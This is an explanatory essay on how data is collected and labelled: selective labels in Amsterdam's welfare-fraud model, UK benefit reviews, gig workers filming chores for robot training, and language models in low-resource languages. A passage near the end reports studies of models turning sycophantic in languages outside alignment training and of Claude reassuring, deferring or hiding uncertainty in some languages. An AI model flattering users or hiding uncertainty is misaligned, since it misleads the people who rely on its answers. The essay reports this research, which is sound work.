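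Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups, sometimes by making the group that caseworkers suspect less look riskier. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 50 in each group have serious faults. Caseworkers are quicker to suspect group A, so they investigate 75 of its applications and only 50 of group B's, and they find 30 faulty ones in each group. In the records, 40% of A's investigated applications are faulty, compared with 60% of B's. A model fitted to these records will tend to rate B as riskier if any of its features are correlated with group membership. Yet both groups submitted the same number of faulty applications, and A faced more wrongful investigations than B, 45 compared with 20.

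The city admitted that the labels also depended on how its staff interpreted what was worth investigating, so two officials might have labeled the same application differently.

### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

The city wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly, so it chose a measure that Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share:

false positive share = FP / N

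FP is the number of people in a group whom the model flags wrongly, and N is the number of people in the whole group. An alternative is the false discovery rate, which counts wrong flags as a fraction of all the group's flags:

false discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of people flagged correctly. The two measures gave opposite results for the original model. It wrongly flagged 17.68% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% of Dutch applicants, so it treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the city's measure. But 39.60% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so it treated Dutch applicants worse by the other measure.

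A group's false positive share equals the fraction of its applicants that the model flags multiplied by its false discovery rate. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. As long as those fractions differ, equalizing one measure across the two groups leaves a gap in the other. City officials preferred the false positive share because they thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

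The city's choice also had a practical advantage, since officials can calculate the false positive share by checking only the people the model flags. The more familiar false positive rate divides the number of wrong flags by the number of people in the group whose applications were sound. Calculating it requires knowing whether the applications nobody investigated were sound, and selective labels lack that information.

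### The first test and the repair

In 2022, the city ran the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city examined its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they were instead more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause.

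The contrast resembles the example of groups A and B. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the fraction of a group whose applications were sound. Lighthouse's false positive rates are 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch ones, and this calculation gives sound applications for about 40% of the first group and 53% of the second. Officials had therefore labeled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones investigation-worthy. Such a gap would appear if caseworkers had needed less suspicion to investigate a Dutch applicant, and a model trained on those records could then be biased against non-Dutch applicants even though the caseworkers had been biased against Dutch ones.

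Applicants without Dutch nationality may also really have made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, or officials may have judged their mistakes more strictly. Records of past investigations are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of non-Western nationality and more to those of Western nationality. It did the opposite for applicants with sound applications. Weighting by group size would not have changed the gap in labels between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 records, of which 60 are faulty in the non-Western group and 40 in the Western group. Multiplying the faulty records by 50/60 and 50/40 respectively, and the sound ones by 50/40 and 50/60, gives both groups a weighted total of 50 faulty and 50 sound. An algorithm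 trained on the reweighted data is then much less likely to treat signs of nationality as signs of a faulty application.

On the test data, reweighting by nationality made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Reweighting also widened a disparity that the city had not looked for, in which full-time parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged.

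### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse, Smart Check screened real applications from nearly 1,600 people between June and August 2023. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

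The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It dates the pilot from April to August and reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method," with fewer false positives, but describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse had access to the underlying counts and published its analysis of them. Both accounts say that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and that the city council accepted his decision the next April.

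### What the data can explain

The pilot probably led to too many investigations because faulty applications were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

The shift in wrongful flags from men to women is harder to explain. A threshold that is too low produces more wrongful flags, but does not by itself cause that shift. The reweighting is not an obvious cause either, since it did not target gender and had produced nearly equal shares by nationality on the earlier applications. It may have changed the weight of some feature that is more common among women, or the people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied a year or two earlier.

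Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large would occur in about 15% of such pilots even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less plausible explanation for the same relative difference.

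Individual records could settle some of this, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them, so Lighthouse sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender or parenthood. These totals don't show how the model treated people with combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have made the same mistakes with the same applicants.

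### Fairer than caseworkers, but proportionate?

The city had a reasonable case for trying. Until 2007 it sent someone to every applicant's home, and even under the later, more selective system, more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, wanted checks only on people who needed checking. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. It knew by then that its caseworkers were biased too, and a model's bias is at least easier to measure. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to a process with known flaws. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in that process but postponed it several times.

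In March 2022, before the model was used on any live application, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop the project. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. This objection did not depend on the results of the bias tests. The 3% figure is plausible, because if caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and find nothing wrong in more than half of those cases, at most 3.5% of applicants have a confirmed fault. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism but carried on with the project.

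Smart Check could have met the city's standard by being fairer than caseworkers, but even a perfectly unbiased model would have failed the council's standard because it would still have scored every applicant to find a few. The city's best reply is that caseworkers read every application anyway, and that a good model would have led to fewer intrusive visits. But the pilot did not show that the model was good, and the reply leaves out a cheaper alternative. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, and one council member wondered whether the city should have hired people to talk to residents instead.

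Officials elsewhere should not assume they know what benefit recipients would accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by an AI that wrongly rejected more claims. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other respondents to choose the AI. People who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Because recipients are a minority of the public, a general poll would hide this disagreement.

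### Rotterdam's cruder model

Amsterdam's designers avoided many of the faults of a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. Each year, Rotterdam selected the people with the highest scores for investigation, 1,000 on average. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. The model's programmers had written a test for bias, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

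Here too, the training data came only from people the city had already investigated, who did not represent recipients as a whole. Rotterdam also labeled unintentional breaches of the rules as "fraud". Amsterdam removed the most objectionable inputs and tested for bias at every stage, but it could not learn about applicants its caseworkers had never investigated.

### Who gets reviewed in Britain

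Laws and budgets determine which people an agency investigates, and therefore whose mistakes end up in the data. They can also cut off a source of data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2020 Dutch court ruling that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it violated the right to private life. The audit also notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are rare.

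Britain is moving toward more checks. Since 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff recheck existing claims for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. By March 2025, about 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or roughly £500 per review, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the department had expected.

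In November 2026, it emerged that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running a limited live test of a model that helps choose which claims to review. The department says that the model only helps select cases and that staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals had been upheld, and how both numbers varied by protected characteristics such as sex and disability. The minister replied in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no breakdown.

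The answer and the test are compatible, because a case review is formally a check on accuracy rather than a fraud investigation, though the distinction may matter less to the claimant. Human decision-makers can clear a correct claim that the model selected, but they cannot catch an incorrect claim that it passed over, because they never see it.

The reviews are doubtful training data if the department uses them to improve the model. They began with lower-risk claims that were made during the pandemic and were still being paid, according to the charity Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's targeted case review*. Agents enter data on the reviews by hand, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information*. The outcomes therefore reflect which claims the department chose to examine first and how its agents recorded them.

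The department's earlier model, which flags suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, gives some reason for caution. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. The department's own equality analysis found bias related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

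The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 adds a different source of data. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send banks an Eligibility Verification Notice, which requires them to share limited information about accounts that receive certain benefits. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains that this does not give officials full bank statements. However, a claimant's savings can trigger a check. Banks have nothing to report about people who receive none of the listed benefits, so the Act produces more data on people who are already in the department's files.

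The savings figures leave out the burden a review places on the claimant. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants for the first empirical study of the scheme, which they expect to reach millions of people. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One account cannot show how common such harm is, but the loss function of a model that minimizes wrong payments does not include that harm.

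### Would random checks correct the data?

Random checks would remove the selection that caused Amsterdam's problem, because the people checked would differ from other applicants only by chance. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) studied Rotterdam's model in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* and recommended combining profiling with random samples to break feedback loops, in which an agency finds faults only where it already looks.

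Training a model on random checks alone would require a very large number of them. Amsterdam's training set contained at least 1,700 cases that warranted investigation. If 3% of applications warrant one, the city would have to check nearly 57,000 at random to find as many, and it has only about 35,000 welfare recipients. Its old policy would have solved the problem of selective labels, but it put every applicant through a home visit.

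A smaller random sample could still make the model safer to use. Checking 1,000 applications would show the overall rate of faults to within about one percentage point, which is enough to reveal that a threshold is far too low. But the sample would contain only about 30 faulty applications, too few to compare how often the model misses faults in different groups. The agency would have to keep checking some low-scoring applications indefinitely to make that comparison. If it picked 2% of them at random, each application checked could count as 50 in the analysis, because the chance of selection would be known.

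Even with a perfect sample, the labels would depend on officials' judgment and reflect any bias in it. Random checks also intrude on people who aren't suspected of anything. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more profiling where a review is meant to help people correct mistakes, and their committee suggested that a city might even pay people a small sum to take part. Such checks would be easier to justify to the 97% with nothing to hide, though recipients would have to believe that the purpose had changed.

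Reviewing other payments would improve the data less, since checks on pensioners reveal little about which Universal Credit claims are wrong. But it would spread the burden of scrutiny and show whether Universal Credit claimants make unusually many mistakes. The British government has taken a step in this direction by extending case reviews to Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). However, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) says that these reviews will also target claims "at risk of being incorrect," so they will add another selected sample of people with little money.

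The department could also examine its own mistakes as closely. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary committee's report, errors by officials led to £1.0 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25, and the department has published no analysis of what caused them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam against Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Britain has some of the data such an algorithm would need. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains that the department uses the same reviews to estimate both fraud and error and how much more some claimants could receive. People who have never claimed anything would still be missing from this data, because they have no claim to review.

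## Gig workers: couriers as a source of training and test data

Delivery and ride-hailing apps record their workers far more continuously than welfare offices record applicants. The apps typically log where workers are, how fast they drive, which jobs they accept and how customers rate them. Companies use these records to allocate jobs and set pay. Several platforms now also pay the same workers to film their housework or record their conversations, and sell the recordings to AI developers. The app records affect the workers' own jobs and pay, but a robot trained on their housework videos will probably serve other people.

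### Pay set from drivers' records

Uber used to base its British fares on the distance and duration of the trip and pay drivers the fare minus a fixed cut, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

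Data-protection law lets people in Britain demand a copy of the records a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the records of 258 drivers who had made such requests through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit for gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

How much pay fell depends on what counts as work. Uber counts only the time a driver spends carrying a passenger or driving to collect one. By that measure, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting, and by its definition pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06. The ratio of the two figures is roughly the share of working time for which Uber pays, and it fell from 60% to 53%. About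 four-fifths of the fall in pay by the tribunal's definition therefore came from longer waits, which Uber's measure leaves out. One driver said "it doesn't cost Uber anything" to have everyone on the road at once.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience, but the drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, describes dynamic pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept." That is a plausible interpretation of the pattern, but the drivers' files do not show whether Uber's algorithm uses a driver's past acceptances to set later offers.

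Uber's average cut per trip has stayed at 25%, consistent with the company's claim that it hasn't changed, but Uber can still keep more money overall by taking a larger cut of higher fares. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £10 of the £40. If it takes 10% of the lower fare and 40% of the higher one, its average cut is still 25%, but it keeps £13. Binns and colleagues found this pattern, with higher cuts on higher fares and more than half the fare taken on some trips. They calculate that the amount left to Uber per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. However, these figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, and British retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the two periods, so much of the increase may be inflation.

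Binns and colleagues also tried to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 of its features. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model fitted to trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one fitted to trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well was no longer useful. Their other results support this less clearly, because models fitted to trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well (0.68 and 0.79). An unstable model or a change in Uber's records in 2022 may explain the score of −54 as much as the new pricing does.

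The evidence on pay is better, though it doesn't prove that dynamic pricing was the cause. Demand and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers who ask for their files may be unhappier than most. Uber has records for all of its drivers, including about 100,000 in Britain, so it could run a far stronger analysis than any outsider.

### Paid to wash the dishes

DoorDash, an American delivery company, launched a service called Tasks on March 19, 2026. Its 8 million US contractors, known as Dashers, can take on short jobs for businesses that want information about the physical world. They had completed more than 2 million such tasks since 2024, according to DoorDash's launch announcement (2026). Some tasks, such as photographing a restaurant's dishes or scanning supermarket shelves, appear in the ordinary courier app. The Next Web's *DoorDash launches Tasks* (2026) adds that a Dasher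 can earn around $11 by closing a door that a passenger has left open on a Waymo driverless taxi, which cannot move with a door open.

A separate pilot app offers non-delivery work, including folding clothes on camera, loading a dishwasher or recording an unscripted conversation in Spanish. In *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers*, Lung (2026) describes the instructions for washing dishes by hand. The worker points a body-worn camera down at their hands, scrubs and rinses at least five dishes, and holds each clean one still for a few seconds before starting the next.

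DoorDash shows workers the pay before they accept a task and says it reflects effort and complexity, but it has published no average or minimum. In *DoorDash Is Paying Gig Workers to Deliver Photos of Store Shelves*, Shibu (2026) cites a Texas worker who earned $36 for taking 180 photographs in a grocery store in half an hour, though she made more money delivering food. Her earnings are weak evidence of the rate for household filming, which workers do at home.

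A spokesperson told Lung that DoorDash would use the footage to evaluate its own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology. The company also sells the recordings for training. On its page for business customers, it offers body-camera film of housework for "robotics and humanoid AI training systems" and native-speaker recordings in more than 50 languages and accents. Developers who both train and test on this footage will learn little about how their systems perform in other people's homes. Stored footage can also show whether a model recognizes a wet plate, but not whether a robot would drop it.

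Other platforms have similar programs. In October 2025, Uber added digital tasks to its US driver app. These include uploading restaurant menus and recording speech in several languages, according to PYMNTS's *Gig Economy Becomes New AI Training Ground*. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, pays its workers to photograph shelves. Instawork, which supplies temporary workers to stadiums and hotels, now hires people to film their chores.

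### The places DoorDash left out

DoorDash's announcement says that Tasks and the new app are available in "select places" in the United States, excluding California, New York City, Seattle and Colorado, but gives no reason for the exclusions. Lung calls these areas tightly regulated, and The Next Web notes that their rules on gig work and data privacy are much stricter than those elsewhere. For instance, New York City and Seattle had already set minimum pay for app-based deliveries, which would be hard to reconcile with a fixed price per task and no floor. Regulation is therefore the most likely explanation, though DoorDash has not confirmed it. The company said at launch that it planned to expand, but it does not appear to have lifted any of the four exclusions since.

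About 54 million people, roughly one American in six, live in the excluded places, and none of DoorDash's household footage at launch came from them. Their absence probably matters little for some tasks, because a kitchen in Sacramento is much like one in Phoenix. It may matter more for speech. California has about a quarter of the Americans who speak Spanish at home, and New York City has large Puerto Rican and Dominican communities whose accents differ from those common in Texas. A buyer who tested a speech model only on DoorDash's recordings could not be sure how well it would work for these speakers.

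The gap in California footage is specific to DoorDash's dataset, since competitors film in the state. According to The Star's *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026), Instawork pays $80 for two hours of footage there, and the startup Sunain has more than 1,400 contributors in Los Angeles. Labor rules thus seem to have changed where DoorDash collects its data without stopping other companies from collecting footage in Californian homes.

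### Whose homes the robots learn from

Chatbot developers could start with text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of first-person video showing how hands do ordinary jobs. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang compares three ways to get training data for robots. A person can steer a robot through a task by remote control, which produces good data but requires expensive robots. Software can simulate the task cheaply, but it poorly reproduces physical contact such as the grip needed to pick up a glass. Filming people requires only a camera and an hourly wage, typically between $5 and $20.

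The footage seems to help. The journalist 易 (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. But video does not record force or touch, and developers still have to translate human hand movements into those of a differently built machine.

Companies are collecting large and growing amounts of this data. Micro1, a Californian data company, told Yang that it receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, but that robots will probably need billions of hours. At that rate, collecting one billion hours would take more than 500 years. The robot maker Figure has collected 37.5 million clips through an app that pays people in 112 countries, according to 易. Repetition alone is of limited use, however. *In the Race for Robot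 Training Data* (Shao, 2026) cites Shawn Shen, who runs the data company Memories.ai, as saying that customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, and that two people making coffee in different kitchens can supply useful variation.

Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, told Yang that 90% of his customers are in the United States and that they expect Americans to be the first to afford household robots. Some pay extra for film of homes in the United States, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam. "The India kitchen is very different from the US kitchen," he said, adding that the brooms differ too. His account is unusually direct evidence of how companies decide what goes into a dataset. Low wages are a reason to collect data in poorer countries and the expected market is a reason to collect it in richer ones, but neither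 makes the data representative of the world's households.

Within a country, the footage comes from people who find the fee worth the effort. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a mechanic and a nail-salon employee, film themselves for Sunain in their one-bedroom apartment in Pasadena. Older and disabled people have the most to gain from help at home, but couriers and their neighbors may be younger and fitter. If so, the recordings will rarely show kitchens arranged for a wheelchair or hands with a tremor.

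Rules about what footage is acceptable also shape the data. Reviewers rejected one of the Ahmeds' videos because steam had blocked the view, and the couple stopped cooking steamy dishes. A robot trained on enough such footage might have trouble with a boiling pot, though no one intended to exclude those dishes. People who film dishwashing for DoorDash have to pause with each plate, which people do not do when they wash dishes alone. Sunain, by contrast, asks its contributors to behave naturally and interrupt their cooking to turn off a tap in another room. Instawork's *The human advantage in the robotics revolution* advertises "authentic human behaviors across demographics, tasks, and environments," but offers no breakdown for buyers to check the claim against.

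### The terms of the bargain

The companies argue that workers choose these jobs and know the pay in advance. Salvador Arciga, who has also delivered for DoorDash, told The Star that he had to do his chores anyway. The Ahmeds have earned $1,200 each and put it into savings. In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* (2025), the sociologist Antonio Casilli, a critic of the programs, argues that Uber took data from its drivers for years and has merely decided to start paying for some of it. If he is right, workers are better off than before. But he doubts they will earn much, because his research group found that people who label data for AI earn between $6 and about $120 a month.

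Whether workers choose freely depends on their alternatives. A driver whose hourly pay has fallen is less able to turn down extra work, and the company that sets the delivery rates may also set the price of the footage. Workers also know little about what happens to their recordings. The Next Web points out that DoorDash published nothing at the launch about how long it keeps them or what rights workers have over film of their own homes. Other household members may appear in the background without being paid.

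Contributors in China appear to receive less than half of what their data sells for. Mifeng, a data company that grew out of a robot maker, pays them a basic 20 yuan (under $3) per usable hour, rising to 45 yuan with daily bonuses, according to 易. Comparable data sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Part of the difference covers cleaning and labeling the video. Contributors also pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment, so a person who records two usable hours at the basic rate may take home as little as 1 yuan. Contributors receive nothing more if the footage turns out to be valuable.

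Job displacement is harder to judge. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that robotaxis could put drivers out of work within the next decade and that the company is investing in other ways for them to earn, without knowing which will come first. DoorDash already runs a delivery robot called Dot, and Gil (2026), in *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots*, found that the company was paying drivers about $5 to collect an order and put it inside. Constantin (2026), in *DoorDash’s Tony Xu*, reports that Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, maintains that AI agents will increase the demand for human labor. Both could be true for a while. However, film of dishwashing and laundry threatens couriers less directly than it does cleaners and kitchen staff, most of whom will have had no part in the arrangement.

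### Would a robot work better in a courier's kitchen?

Supplying a larger share of the data benefits people only if they also use the product. Uber's drivers supply records, and Uber tries each new pricing scheme on them, but the scheme does not have to serve their interests. DoorDash couriers who film their housework supply data to train and test other companies' models. They become users only if they can later afford a robot developed with that data, or if a speech model trained on their conversations is built into a product they use.

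There seems to be no published evidence that robots or speech models work better for these workers, or in their homes, than for other people or in other homes. Nvidia's figures are for tasks and don't compare households. There could be a real advantage, because a model trained on footage of small rented kitchens should have less trouble in them. The advantage could also be negligible if the model can learn the same things from footage of enough other homes.

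A direct test would put the same robot in the homes of people who had filmed for it, similar people who had not, and people in the places DoorDash left out. If the robot completed a chore in 70% of homes in one group and 60% in another, researchers would need about 350 homes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running a model on stored video costs far less than taking a robot to a thousand homes, so developers have a strong incentive to keep testing on video of homes they have already paid to film.

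## English speakers: language models across the world's languages

Internet text gave chatbot developers a head start over robot makers, but most of it comes from people who write in a few languages, above all English. A *low-resource language* has little digital text, speech or test material for its number of speakers. One example is Yoruba, which about 46 million people speak, mostly in Nigeria, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on African languages. That is more than speak Polish, yet Yoruba speakers are at a disadvantage at almost every stage of a model's development.

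### Web pages per speaker

Estimates of English's share of the web depend on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August, almost the same as a year earlier. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that only 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. A model can learn only from pages that somebody has collected, so for training, these collections matter more than the web as a whole. Common Crawl is a nonprofit whose free copies of the web are a standard source of training text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July crawl. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased toward English.

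Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list the share of crawled web pages and the number of speakers for 30 languages. English has 41.06% of pages and about 1.5 billion speakers, including people who learned it as a second language. Tagalog has 0.010% of pages and 80 million speakers, so English has about 220 times as many pages per speaker. For Tamil, with 0.049% of pages and 85 million speakers, the ratio is about 48. Tagalog's share is small partly because Filipinos often write in English online. Many of them can also use a chatbot in English, but people who speak only Tagalog cannot.

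In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. Languages of wealthy countries were well represented, while those spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries were underrepresented, even when they had hundreds of millions of speakers. The analysis concludes that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in the places where information is hardest to get, although it measures web addresses rather than accuracy.

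Burkert and colleagues measured performance by having models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, with a panel of three other models judging how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's crawl share. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.001% of the crawl to 0.01% is as large a step as going from 1% to 10%, although the second step takes a thousand times more text. A modest effort to collect text could therefore greatly improve models' performance in a small language.

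*AfrIFact* (2026) reports 239 megabytes of Yoruba text in MADLAD, a large multilingual web dataset. That is roughly five characters per speaker. Swahili has ten times as much text, at 2,400 megabytes. Some of the available text is unusable. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) examined the largest source of text in Somali, a language with 25 million speakers. It found that even after the source's own cleaning, 56% of the documents contained garbled characters and 17% were exact duplicates.

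### What the same sentence costs

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats until the list is full. Common English words thus become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

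The handicap for a language L is a ratio:

P(L) = tokens needed for a text in L / tokens needed for the same text in English

Companies charge software developers by the token, and a model writes one token at a time. If P is 2, the same answer costs twice as much and takes twice as long. The model's context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, also holds half as much.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured this ratio on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. OpenAI has used the newer of its two tokenizers below since GPT-4o, including for GPT-5. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, builds models for Indian languages.

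| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Arimbur and colleagues estimate that, at November 2026 prices, a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's larger model, the Odia service would cost about $54. A developer's choice of model can thus affect the cost more than the token ratio does, but they did not compare the quality of the answers.

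*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted 2.26 tokens per word for Yoruba on GPT-5's tokenizer, against 1.22 for English, a ratio of 1.85. At GPT-5's November price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a service handling a million exchanges, each with a 1,000-word question and a 1,000-word answer, would pay about $13,700 in English and $25,400 in Yoruba. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words or 57,000 Yoruba words.

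Somide treats these per-word ratios as each language's disadvantage relative to English in expressing the same meaning, which is right only if both languages use the same number of words to express it. Amharic, with a ratio of 7.36, often expresses in one word what takes English several, so its disadvantage is probably smaller. Yoruba tends to use many short words, so its disadvantage may be larger than its ratio of 1.85.

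Splitting words into more tokens may also make a model less accurate. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. But languages whose words are split into many tokens also tend to have little training text, so either could explain the lower accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. That is an upper limit, because only the computation that compares tokens with one another grows with the square of their number.

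### Human judgments in other languages

After training a model on web text, developers adjust it using people's judgments of which answers are better. Both where these raters live and the language they work in matter. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, cite a 2024 study in which this training often improved models' behavior more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) tested in 38 languages whether models tell users what they want to hear. It describes a collapse of alignment, on both harmless and dangerous topics, in languages left out of the models' alignment training. The researchers used translation software to produce the questions, so some of the collapse may come from bad translations.

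The same model can behave differently even across widely used languages. In July 2026, Anthropic published research on the values its model Claude expresses in different languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter on translation and technology, summarizes the results. Claude tended to challenge assumptions in English and Russian, reassure in Hindi and defer in Arabic. In Indonesian, it carried out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. Some of these differences may suit local expectations of politeness, but Indonesian speakers need to know when an answer is a guess as much as English speakers do.

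The leading developers do not appear to publish how many of their human judgments are in each language, so this stage is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### What a translated test hides

Most tests in other languages began as English tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset as one entry, the paper found that 56% of entries were translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language being tested, and the rest were partial adaptations. The ten best-resourced languages each had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for only one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts into categories.

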